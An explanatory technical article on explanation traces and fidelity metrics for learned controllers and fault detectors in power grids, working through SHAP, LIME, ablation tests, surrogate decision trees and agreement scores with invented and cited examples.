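# Explanation traces and explanation fidelity as metrics for AI controllers in safety-critical infrastructure

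## What an explanation trace and a fidelity score are

An explanation trace is a stored record that links one decision of an automated system to its inputs, its intermediate steps, the alternatives it rejected and any reasons attached to it. A fidelity score, which many papers call a faithfulness score, measures how closely an explanation of that decision matches what the system computed or did. Both now matter for infrastructure because learned systems, especially neural networks, are starting to run or advise on power grids and similar plant, and even the people who build a neural network often cannot work out how it produced an output. *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* (Butt and Schäfer, 2024) gives two reasons for wanting explanations from learned grid controllers: operators have to be convinced by a stabilising action, and somebody has to investigate the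 damage after a failure. An explanation can serve one of these purposes well and be useless for the other.

### The control loop

A controller measures a physical process, decides on an action, sends it to the equipment and measures again, so each decision takes into account the effects of the one before. RTE, the French transmission grid operator, uses a controller called NAZA for its lower-voltage lines. According to Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, it covers an area of about ten substations and takes corrective action within seconds, following set-points from a slower layer in the control centre. The French energy regulator, CRE (2026), reports that the roll-out of NAZA is speeding up. *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes an RTE design for zones with large batteries, in which a local controller sends orders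 to the battery and to power plants every five seconds. This controller has no forecast, so a scheduler above it handles preventive action.

NAZA optimises over an explicit model of the grid and has no learned part. An AI controller works in the same loop, but uses a learned system to repeatedly choose or recommend control actions for a physical process in response to measurements.

"Chooses or recommends" covers both systems that act, such as NAZA, and systems that only advise, such as GridOptions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It sets out evidence for and against a range of options and leaves the choice to the operator, the person who supervises the system and can accept, change or override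 its actions. Both kinds of system can use the same technology. In a demonstration in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), a learned search agent produces a ranked list of switching actions, and a human tests them in a power-flow simulation and picks one. GAIA, one of the language-model systems in the survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), also leaves final decisions to human dispatchers.

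When an explanation is useful depends on whether the AI advises an operator or issues orders itself. An adviser's explanation arrives before the action, while the operator can still refuse. When a controller runs on a five-second cycle, nobody reads the explanation before the order goes out, so it is mostly for people who review the decision later.

### One decision and its trace

In an invented example, transmission line L7 carries power from west to east and has a thermal limit of 500 MW, which is roughly what it can carry continuously without overheating. At 17:40 it is carrying 540 MW, or 108% of the limit. PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, gives its dispatchers 15 minutes to bring a line back under its normal rating without cutting off customers, according to its transmission manual (PJM, 2026). Above the much higher "load dump" rating, they have five minutes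 and may cut off customers. The manual lists redispatch as one remedy, which means lowering one generator's output and raising another's.

The controller in the example does this with a neural network that scores a few candidate actions. A power-flow simulation then rules out any candidate that would leave a line above its limit, and the controller orders the highest-scoring action that remains. Generator A is west of L7 and generator B is east of it. Each megawatt of generation shifted from A to B reduces the flow on L7 by 0.6 MW, because the other 0.4 MW was flowing along parallel lines. Shifting 100 MW therefore cuts the flow on L7 by 60 MW, to 480 MW, or 96% of its limit.

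| Field | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|
| Time and software | 17:40:00, network version 3.2 |
| Main inputs | L7 at 540 MW; A at 400 MW; B at 150 MW; wind farm W at 90 MW; 60 further readings |
| Limit in force | L7: 500 MW, warm-weather daytime rating |
| Room to move in five minutes | A down by up to 120 MW; B up by up to 100 MW |
| Candidate 1 | Move 100 MW from A to B: score 0.71; L7 falls to 96%; passes |
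| Candidate 2 | Cut W by 75 MW, raise B by 75 MW: score 0.17; L7 falls to 99%; passes |
| Candidate 3 | Switch lines at a substation: score 0.09; L7 falls to 91% but line L9 rises to 103%; discarded |
| Candidate 4 | Do nothing: score 0.03; L7 stays at 108%; discarded |
| Action | A down 100 MW, B up 100 MW |
| Outcome | 17:45:00, L7 at 482 MW |

The fields, but not the figures, draw heavily on *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026). The paper's controller for a simulated grid also has no learned decision rule. It checks how much each generator can change its output in one step, simulates each candidate action ten minutes ahead and compares the result with doing nothing.

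An explanation of the decision might read: "L7 was at 108% of its limit. Moving 100 MW from generator A to generator B brings L7 to 96% within five minutes and overloads no other line."

That is a written account, meaning prose that a person, a template or a language model composes about the decision. Four other kinds will recur:

- An attribution is a set of numbers that divides the network's output, here the score of 0.71, among its input features.
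- A surrogate is a simpler, readable model that someone has fitted to imitate the network, for instance a decision tree with a branch for "L7 above 100%".
- A log is the run of timestamped entries that the system stored as it worked.
- A self-report is a model's own statement of which evidence or reasons it used, such as the answer a language model gives when an operator asks why it recommended the shift.

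Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish after-the-fact explanations from models that a person can read directly in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. If a small decision tree ran the grid, the tree would be its own explanation. An explanation of a neural network is always separate from the network itself, so it can differ from what the network actually does.

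### Five questions inside one word

People who ask whether the controller is "explainable" may be asking any of five things, and the answers are largely independent of one another.

A trace is complete if an outsider could use it alone to reconstruct what information the controller had and what it did. The entry most likely to be missing is the line's limit. PJM's line ratings vary with air temperature and between day and night, and when PJM and a line's owner disagree over a rating, PJM uses the lower figure until they resolve it. A flow of 540 MW is 108% of a 500 MW limit but 98% of a 550 MW limit. A trace that recorded only "108%" would therefore omit the limit the decision depended on, even if the decision was sound and the explanation persuaded everyone. A complete trace may still not explain the network's scores; the trace above records the network's inputs and scores, but not why those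 inputs produced those scores.

**Fidelity** is how well the explanation matches the system. Suppose that in training the shift from A to B usually worked well on weekday evenings, so the network learned to score it highly at about 17:40 whatever the reading on L7. The trace would look the same. An engineer can check by feeding the recorded inputs back in with L7 reset to 90% and everything else unchanged. If the score for the shift drops from 0.71 to 0.12, the reading on L7 mattered a great deal. If it drops only to 0.69, the explanation does not match the system, although every figure in it is correct. This kind of test is called an ablation, and the size of the drop (0.59 or 0.02) is a simple fidelity score. The test is imperfect because the flows no longer add up with L7 at 90% and its neighbours at their old values, so the network may be reacting to a grid state that could not occur.

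Another common score is agreement:

fidelity = situations in which explanation and controller give the same action ÷ all situations tested

Agreement scores suit surrogate models, but a surrogate can often match a controller's outputs while relying on different information. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, fitted a decision tree to a learned grid controller, and the tree picked the controller's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. Yet the controller depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree depended mainly on how the substations were connected. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match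 as well. Agreement scores measure only behavioural faithfulness. Nobody can observe the match in reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* describes faithfulness as still an open validation problem because conclusions from different proxies can vary across tasks and models. A fidelity score such as 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was compared.

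**Does the text match the record?** Semantic fidelity requires a written explanation to state the same facts, directions, quantities and conditions as the trace. "Moving 100 MW from B to A" fails because the trace records a move from A to B. A checker can catch this error without access to the network, which makes this by far the easiest of the five tests to automate. But without that access, the test can't establish what drove the decision. The explanation of the L7 decision would pass even if the network was in effect basing it on the time of day. An explanation can also name the right cause and still fail because a number is wrong, as in "L7 was at 118%, so output moved from A to B".

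The two kinds of match are easy to confuse. For example, *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs (2026)* describes a system in which conventional tools compute which parts of a damaged grid's monitoring to restore, and a language model puts the result into words. The evaluation compares the model's rationales with ones that humans wrote from the same tool outputs. Agreement is good evidence that the text fits the record, but weaker evidence about which parts of the record the model used to write it.

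In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make a distinction that most later work follows, between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. For example, training a text generator on human-written explanations rewards plausible explanations but does not guarantee that they are faithful. They argue that when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation's plausibility does not depend on whether the model was correct.

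A plausible account for L7 might be "Output moved from A to B to relieve L7 ahead of the evening peak, in line with standard practice." This reads better than the plain version, but nothing in the trace supports the phrase "in line with standard practice." A list of 64 attribution values, meanwhile, could be entirely faithful without helping an operator understand the decision. High operator ratings in a survey are therefore evidence that explanations are plausible, but they cannot replace a fidelity test, because operators cannot see the computation.

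Phillips and colleagues treat the accuracy of a decision and the accuracy of its explanation as separate properties, so a wrong decision can have a faithful explanation. Suppose the meter on L7 had stuck at 108% while the true flow was 400 MW. The explanation would still be faithful to the controller, because the controller did respond to the 108% reading. It would also match the record and convince the reader, but the 100 MW shift would have been unnecessary.

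The Boeing 737 MAX is a real and much graver example. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a study for Idaho National Laboratory, reviews the case for the nuclear industry. Flight software pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep a climb, and in two fatal accidents the sensor was wrong. "Nose down because the measured angle is too high" would have been a perfectly faithful explanation of a disastrous action. It would also have been useful, because it would have directed the pilots' attention to the sensor. The pilots had no such explanation, and their operations manual did not mention the software.

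### Who needs which answer

Skraaning and colleagues name comprehensibility and traceability as central tenets for the safe operation of highly automated plants. Comprehensibility means that operators must be able to understand and predict the automation's behaviour in order to rely on it appropriately. Traceability means that licence holders and regulators must be able to establish how and why a failure occurred so that it does not happen again. An explanation trace provides more traceability when an outsider can follow more of the factors in a decision back to recorded evidence.

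The operator watching L7 has at most 15 minutes and probably other alarms, so a usable explanation at that point is one or two sentences giving the line, the move, the expected result and perhaps the consequence of doing nothing. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a tornado warning, which contains almost no reasoning and is right for its purpose. But the two-sentence account of the L7 decision leaves out the wind farm option, which also passed the simulation, so an operator who would have preferred it never learns that it existed. Control-room experiments have found mixed results on whether fuller explanations help crews.

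An auditor reviews thousands of decisions over months, so one good sentence about the 17:40 decision is of little use. The auditor needs traces in a uniform format, the version of the network that produced each trace, and a way to run recorded inputs through that version again. This makes it possible to check, for example, in what share of evening redispatches the reading on the overloaded line made any difference. EU law now requires some of this.

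Accident investigators usually start from a single decision. They need a complete trace most of all, because they cannot recover a reading that the system did not store. A fluent summary without the data behind it can mislead them by suggesting a cause before they have looked for one.

One record can serve all of these people if its designers separate content from presentation. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, report a seminar discussion of a navigation system that takes a driver off the motorway and straight back on. The log of traffic messages, which includes an accident report, fully explains the detour to an engineer but hardly explains it to an average driver, who would be better served by a symbol on the map carrying the same information. The IEEE's draft standard P7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems, which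 Skraaning and colleagues summarise, similarly sets separate, testable levels of transparency for users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the wider public. A controller could thus reach a high level for control-room staff and a low one for anyone who has to work out a year later why L7 tripped.

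## A perfect fidelity score for a grid fault detector

Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, report a fidelity score of 1.00 for their explanations of a neural network and conclude that the explanations are faithful. The network takes six inputs, the current and voltage in each phase of a three-phase power line, and labels each record "normal" or "fault". It detects faults but does not control equipment such as breakers or generators. However, researchers apply the same explanation method to learned controllers, and with only six inputs the arithmetic is easy to follow.

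The data set has 12,001 records, 45.8% of them faults, and the detector's network labels 99.0% of the test records correctly. Two methods, SHAP and LIME, produce attributions for its outputs, and a language model turns these into five bullet points.

### How SHAP and LIME divide up an output

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's profit among its players. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the players could join. In SHAP, the players are the input features, and the profit is the difference between the model's output for one record and its average output over a reference set of records, known as the baseline. A feature joins when its actual reading replaces readings from the reference set.

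Take an invented detector with three inputs, a baseline of 0.30 and an output of 0.90 for the record in question:

| Actual readings supplied | Average fault score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Phase-A current | 0.70 |
| Phase-B current | 0.35 |
| Phase-C voltage | 0.35 |
| Phase-A and phase-B currents | 0.85 |
| Phase-A current, phase-C voltage | 0.75 |
| Phase-B current, phase-C voltage | 0.40 |
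| All three | 0.90 |

The phase-A current adds 0.40 if it joins before the phase-B current and 0.50 if it joins after. Each happens in half of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.45. By the same reckoning the phase-B current gets 0.10 and the phase-C voltage gets 0.05. The three values add up to 0.60, exactly the gap between 0.30 and 0.90. For n features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

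where the sum runs over every subset S of the other features, |S| is the size of the subset and v(S) is the average output with only the readings in S supplied.

The number of subsets doubles with every added input. A computer can evaluate all 64 subsets of six inputs, but 37 inputs give about 137 billion. KernelSHAP, the usual shortcut, samples the subsets, favouring very small and very large ones. For each sampled subset, it keeps the actual readings of the chosen inputs, fills in the rest from the reference set and averages the model's outputs. It then fits a linear regression to those averages, with one coefficient per input, constrained so that the coefficients add up to the gap between output and baseline. With enough samples, the coefficients converge on the Shapley values.

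LIME also fits a linear model, but to randomly altered copies of the record, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Its coefficients don't have to add up to a set total, as SHAP's values do. According to *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022), this property of SHAP, called local accuracy, is what distinguishes it from the original LIME.

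### Where the 1.00 comes from

Nanduri and colleagues compute the fidelity of SHAP attributions as

fidelity = 1 − MSE( f(X), φ₀ + Σφᵢ(X) ) ÷ Var( f(X) )

f(X) denotes the network's outputs on the test records, and φ₀ is the baseline. MSE is the mean squared difference between each output and the sum of its attributions plus the baseline, and Var is the variance of the outputs. In the invented example, 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.90, so the error is zero and the score is 1.00.

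Reversing the list, so that the phase-A current gets 0.05 and the phase-C voltage gets 0.45, leaves the sum at 0.90 and the score at 1.00. Giving each feature 0.20 would also score 1.00. But an engineer who trusted the reversed list would first check the phase-C voltage sensor, whose reading moved the fault score by only 0.05.

Nanduri and colleagues defend the formula by arguing that, because KernelSHAP is an approximation, the score shows how close the approximation is. But the approximation doesn't affect the total. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, show that meeting the constraint takes just two evaluations, one with no actual readings supplied and one with all of them. Sampling affects only how the method splits a fixed total, so a run with far too few samples would also score 1.00. (Some implementations replace the constraint with a very large weight, such as the million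 that *shapr* (2025) mentions, which leaves a negligible gap.) Covert and Lee also provide uncertainty estimates for the individual attributions, which would have shown how close the approximation was.

The same paper reports a fidelity of 0.985 on the same data for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and suggests that forests are harder to approximate. But the Shapley total is exact for any model, so a correct calculation should give the forest 1.00 too. The shortfall probably comes from a mismatch in the baseline or the output scale.

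One of the detector's mistakes shows how little its fidelity score has to do with whether it is right. The paper breaks down two outputs, one correct and one wrong, both starting from a baseline of 0.445. In each case the six attributions add up to about −0.45, so the output is close to zero, meaning "normal". The wrong output was therefore apparently a missed fault. The paper suggests that the linear explanation failed to capture some combination of features, but the sum reproduces the output accurately, so the error was in the network's classification of the line.

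The second metric is stability, which compares the attributions φ(x) for a record with the attributions φ(x′) for a slightly altered copy:

stability = 1 − E‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ÷ E‖φ(x)‖

E means the average over records, and the double bars mean the length of the list treated as a vector. The detector's stability score is 0.998. Stability is more informative than fidelity because it can be low even when fidelity is high. On a second task, predicting the energy use of buildings, a neural network's explanations scored 0.998 for fidelity but 0.719 for stability, and the paper calls them less trustworthy. However, stability cannot detect an error that is the same in every record. Reversing the order of the attributions in every record would leave all the lengths, and therefore the score, unchanged. So would a programming error that swapped two column labels. The paper's text mislabels the phase-C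 voltage as "current c" in one place, which is harmless in prose, but neither metric would detect the same mistake in the code.

The paper also defines a fidelity score for LIME, which measures how well the linear model fits the network's outputs on the altered copies. That score could be low, since the linear model isn't guaranteed to fit well, but the paper reports figures only for SHAP.

The language model receives the prediction, the highest-ranked features, the direction in which each one pushed the output, and the fidelity and stability scores. Nanduri and colleagues use a fixed prompt to request an overview, the key findings, the most important features, the model's behaviour and any potential issues, in language suited to non-technical readers. The prompt therefore includes the 1.00 as a measure of reliability, and the score may appear in the text for readers who have no way of knowing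 what it measures. The researchers do not score the text itself, which would require comparing it separately with the record.

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) uses "explanation fidelity" in a much stricter sense, for the overlap between an explanation and a trusted reference explanation. By the paper's formula, the reversed list scores −0.22 when the correct Shapley values are the reference. Someone has to supply that reference. Readers' judgment is a poor substitute, since altered explanations of a text classifier could fool people in the paper's experiment with 200 participants.

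### Tests that an explanation can fail

A better test is to predict the model's behavior from the attributions and check the prediction against the model. The simplest such test is deletion by rank, an ablation that resets the highest-ranked feature to reference values. In the invented example, resetting the phase-A current, which the correct list ranks first, cuts the fault score from 0.90 to 0.40. Resetting the phase-C voltage, which the reversed list ranks first, cuts the score only to 0.85. Testers can also keep only the top-ranked features and check that the output stays high.

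Deletion by rank uses only the order of the attributions. Infidelity, a metric that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out alongside seven others, uses their sizes too:

infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

I is a perturbation of the input, φ·I is the change in output that the attributions predict, and the inner bracket is the change that actually occurs. Lower infidelity is better. SHAP values are in units of output, so in the example φ·I is the attribution of the feature the tester removes. Removing the features one at a time gives an average infidelity of about 0.002 for the correct list and 0.12 for the reversed one. The correct list's infidelity is above zero because each current's effect on the output depends partly on the other current, and a single number per feature cannot express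 that.

Like the L7 ablation, both tests may produce physically impossible inputs. In a healthy three-phase line, the three currents add up to roughly zero at every instant, and replacing the phase-A current with a value from another record breaks that relation. KernelSHAP fills in missing readings the same way because it assumes that features are independent. An explanation can therefore match the test results for states that never occur.

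Conditional Shapley values, which the *shapr* software computes, reduce the problem by filling in missing readings with values consistent with the ones supplied. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant called Causal SHAP that also accounts for dependencies between features. But if two readings move together, a conditional method can credit one that the network doesn't use, because knowing it helps to predict the other.

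Another option is retraining, in which the tester removes the top-ranked features from the whole data set, trains a new network without them and measures how much accuracy drops. The inputs are not unfamiliar to the new network, because it learned from data of the same kind. But it is a different network, and if the phase-A current is missing, it can often work out that current from the other two and perform just as well, even if the original relied on phase A completely. Retraining shows which readings contain information that the others lack, which is useful for deciding where to install sensors but less informative about the detector already in service.

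The most direct test is to explain a model whose correct explanation is known in advance. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with small models built to behave in known ways. Power engineers can sometimes get the correct explanation from physics. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Power Systems* (Hamilton et al., 2022) uses SHAP values to derive power transfer distribution factors, which engineers can also calculate independently. These factors measure how much the flow on a line changes when a generator's output changes, like the 0.6 MW per megawatt in the L7 example. This is evidence that SHAP can recover the physics of a grid. But line flows respond almost linearly to generation, and linear relations are the easiest case for SHAP. A fault detector has to learn much less regular relations.

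### What a correct attribution leaves open

An engineer will usually want to use Shapley values to answer questions such as "would the fault score fall if this current were a little lower?" Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for flexible models, even exact Shapley values may not help at all with such questions.

An example with one input shows why. The baseline is a current of 100 A, where the fault score is 0.20, and the record has a current of 500 A and a score of 0.90, so the attribution is +0.70. In one network, the score rises steadily with current, so a slight increase from 500 A would raise it further. In another, the score peaks at 450 A and is already falling at 500 A, so the same increase would lower it. Both networks give the same attribution because SHAP compares the record with a distant baseline, while the engineer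 is asking about small changes around the record.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Linear means that if a model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, another popular method. The theorem also needs two conditions on the setting:

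- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the record, and some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The family of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the record and bend in straight segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size, including the type that Nanduri and colleagues use, generally satisfy this.

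Then take any two candidate behaviours near the record, for example "the score rises with the current" and "the score falls with the current", and any rule that chooses between them by looking only at the attributions. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case rates of correctly recognising each of the two behaviours. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and any rule that does better on one must do worse on the other. The proof generalises the example with one current. It keeps the model's behaviour near the record fixed and changes the function further away until the attribution takes any chosen value.

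This is a worst-case result, so SHAP could still work well on the networks people actually train if those are less extreme than the ones in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, training ten networks on each. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the record), sometimes did much better on tabular data. The experiments did not include grid data, so they do not show how well SHAP would do on a fault detector, but anyone who relies on it there should have to show that it works.

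The theorem does not apply to linear models, which is consistent with the success with power transfer distribution factors. The gradient is also reliable for small enough changes. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations detect over 90% of a model's real sensitivities to ten features, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. This takes very little compute for a network with six inputs.

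Power engineers often make the inference that the theorem undermines. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) notes that studies of grid stability and dispatch often treat features with high attributions as critical parts of the system, because changing them can change the model's output significantly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that attributions to individual features can fail even on very simple functions if the inputs include just one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead, which for a fault detector might mean giving one number for all three currents.

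### Whether the tests agree with one another

The choice of fidelity test matters because different tests can rank the same explanations differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. It recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable result from testing attribution methods on relational databases. Methods that ranked the columns similarly mostly had similar fidelity scores. On one task, however, two methods had close scores even though the similarity between their rankings was only 0.68, so close scores do not show that two explanations identify the same causes.

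Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is not measurement error. They prove that infidelity, deletion and the test of keeping only the selected features can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. For example, suppose a line has two identical current meters, a main one and a backup. The baseline fault score is 0.30, either meter raises it by 0.50, having both adds nothing more, and a voltage reading adds 0.10. One explanation names the main meter and another names the voltage. Deleting the main meter changes nothing, because the backup takes over, while deleting the voltage lowers the score by 0.10, so deletion favours the voltage explanation. Keeping only the main meter gives 0.80 and keeping only the voltage gives 0.40, so that test favours the main meter explanation.

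Both tests are legitimate because they check different claims. Deletion checks whether the detector needed a reading, and the other test checks whether that reading was enough to trigger the alarm. A list of attributions alone doesn't explicitly make either claim. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to justify their choice of test by what the explanation is for. An investigator asking whether a broken meter would have hidden a fault needs deletion, while an engineer worried that one faulty meter could trip a line by itself needs the other test.

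### Attributions for learned controllers

Several groups have applied SHAP to systems that control a grid, at least in simulation. In *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used Deep-SHAP, a faster version for neural networks, on a controller that had learned emergency actions by trial and error. Butt and Schäfer call the results initial interpretations and say that explanations of such systems are still mostly missing. In *Data-driven active corrective control in power systems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), a team from the grid company State Grid Hubei and Wuhan University, explained a controller that relieves overloaded lines on a grid with 36 buses, or connection points. Because real grids are rarely in trouble, the team discarded many of the normal states before computing attributions. This makes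 sense for studying emergencies, but if the same sample also serves as the baseline, it changes what every attribution is measured against.

*XRL-LLM* (Jadhav, Sevak and Bui, 2026), which shares an author with the fault-detector study, goes further and describes its explanations as a complete and faithful decomposition with "no unexplained residual". This is the additive argument again. The paper's controller keeps voltages within limits on a simulated 33-bus network by switching capacitor banks and adjusting transformers. It has 37 inputs, and KernelSHAP samples only 80 altered versions of these inputs for each explanation, so the split between features could be quite rough.

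But Jadhav and colleagues then run a test that an explanation can fail. They take the bus voltage with the largest attribution and change the load at that bus to bring the voltage closer to normal. They recalculate the power flow, so that all 33 voltages are physically consistent, and check whether the controller chooses a different action. Under critical loading they report a faithfulness of 0.81, which is far more informative than a guaranteed 1.00. However, changing one load also moves the other voltages. If the action changes, the load at that bus evidently mattered, but the controller may have been responding to the voltage at a neighbouring bus.

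Engineers who use attributions can reasonably reply that they want leads for debugging, which do not need to be guaranteed correct. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which explains a learned controller for industrial compressed air, recommends SHAP breakdowns of single decisions for checking edge cases and debugging. It also plots attributions against sensor readings to see whether the controller has learned a physically plausible relation. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos et al., 2026) likewise discusses explainable AI as a "diagnostic layer" for grid security.

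The missed fault in the Nanduri study illustrates their point. The phase-B voltage had an attribution of −0.13 in the correctly labelled record and +0.11 in the missed fault. An engineer could reasonably start by varying that voltage in the recorded input and watching the output. If the attribution turns out to be misleading, the engineer has lost a few minutes of computing time. An auditor who accepts the same attribution as proof of why the detector missed the fault, because the fidelity score is 1.00, does not run this test and so would not discover the error.

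## Simple models that stand in for a learned controller

An attribution explains one output at a time. To describe how a controller behaves in general, engineers can fit a surrogate to thousands of its decisions, usually a decision tree, a set of rules or a graph of typical states. LIME does the same for a single record, fitting a linear model around it. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley (2020) distinguishes two reasons for fitting a surrogate. Engineers may want to study a neural network that stays in service, or to replace the network with the more readable model. A tree can be good for one purpose and poor for the other, and the usual fidelity score doesn't show which purpose it suits.

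### How to extract a tree

Many learned controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to increase a numerical reward as it tries actions in a simulator. The simplest way to copy the finished controller, called behaviour cloning, is to run it, record each state of the plant with the action chosen, and fit a decision tree to these pairs with standard software.

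The weakness of behaviour cloning is that the records cover only states that the controller itself reaches. Once the tree makes a different choice, the plant may enter a state unlike anything in the records, and the tree's next choice there is little better than a guess. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger:

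1. Run the controller, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree run the simulated plant, and record the states it reaches.
3. Feed those states to the controller to find out what it would have done in each.
4. Add the new pairs to the data, fit a new tree to everything, and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the tree that performs best in validation runs. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 small models to expert networks on standard benchmarks. DAgger produced better models than behaviour cloning on both simple control problems and simulated robots.

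### A decision tree for a small power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds fitted a decision tree to a learned controller for a simulated power grid with 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. Every five minutes, the controller picks one of 219 actions, which relieve overloaded lines by changing how equipment connects inside the substations. The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and its training skipped calm periods.

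To collect data for the tree, Dmitruka and Freivalds ran the trained network and kept only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. They sampled three actions per state from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different actions. They then fitted a tree with at most 100 leaves and, for comparison, a random forest of 100 larger trees. They describe no DAgger rounds, so both models apparently learned only from states that the network had reached. They ran the final test on 100 unseen episodes of up to three weeks each.

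| | Doing nothing | Neural network | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | – | – | 199 | 190,628 |
| Picks the network's first choice | – | – | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Picks one of its top three | – | – | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Mean reward | 1,821 | 4,530 | 5,584 | 5,581 |
| Episodes that lasted three weeks | 3 | 37 | 59 | 59 |

The tree and the forest both outperformed the network they copied. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this is because the network was only partly trained and still chose somewhat randomly between actions it rated about equally, whereas the tree always picks the same action in the same state. Always taking the network's top-rated action would show how much of the gap is due to randomness. Agreement with the network was a poor guide to performance here, since the forest performed as well as the tree despite agreeing with the network much less often.

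The 78.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because one leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always selects the same action, number 147, which reconfigures substation 8. If the test states divide among the leaves in the same way, the other leaves can contribute at most 10.4 percentage points to the agreement score. A tree with no branches that always chose action 147 would therefore agree with the network at least about 68% of the time. The 99.9% is lenient for a similar reason, since two actions dominate the network's choices and the tree only has to match one of the network's top three.

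### What an agreement score counts

The agreement score is the share of tested states in which the surrogate and the controller choose the same action. It depends heavily on which states the tester includes.

Suppose an engineer records 10,000 states of a grid, of which 100 are emergencies. The controller acts in every emergency and does nothing otherwise. An idle surrogate that always says "do nothing" agrees with it in 9,900 states, or 99%, and in none of the emergencies. An active surrogate takes the right action in 90 of the emergencies but also does some needless switching in 300 calm states. It agrees in only 9,690 states. Let a mishandled emergency cost 1,000 units and a needless switch cost 1:

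| Measure | Idle surrogate | Active surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in all 10,000 states | 99% | 96.9% |
| Agreement in the 100 emergencies | 0% | 90% |
| Total cost of the disagreements | 100,000 | 10,300 |

The last row is a value-based measure because it measures how much the disagreements worsen the outcome. Another such measure is the total reward when the surrogate controls the simulated plant, as in the grid study. The idle surrogate has the highest overall agreement but would fail on either measure.

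Leaving out calm states helps, but the score then depends largely on which states are left out. If the engineer keeps the 100 emergencies and 100 calm states with heavily loaded lines, the idle surrogate's score drops from 99% to 50%. A few actions can still dominate the filtered data. In the grid study, the network produced 149 different actions in states above the 85% threshold, but it produced action 147 about 2,700 times and action 67 about 1,540 times, so a surrogate can score well while ignoring nearly all the others. *ReShap* (2026) reports an extreme case from two video games, where the recorded runs of one controller contained only one action, and any surrogate that repeated it would have scored 100%. An agreement score is much easier to interpret alongside a breakdown by action and the score of the best rule that always picks the same action.

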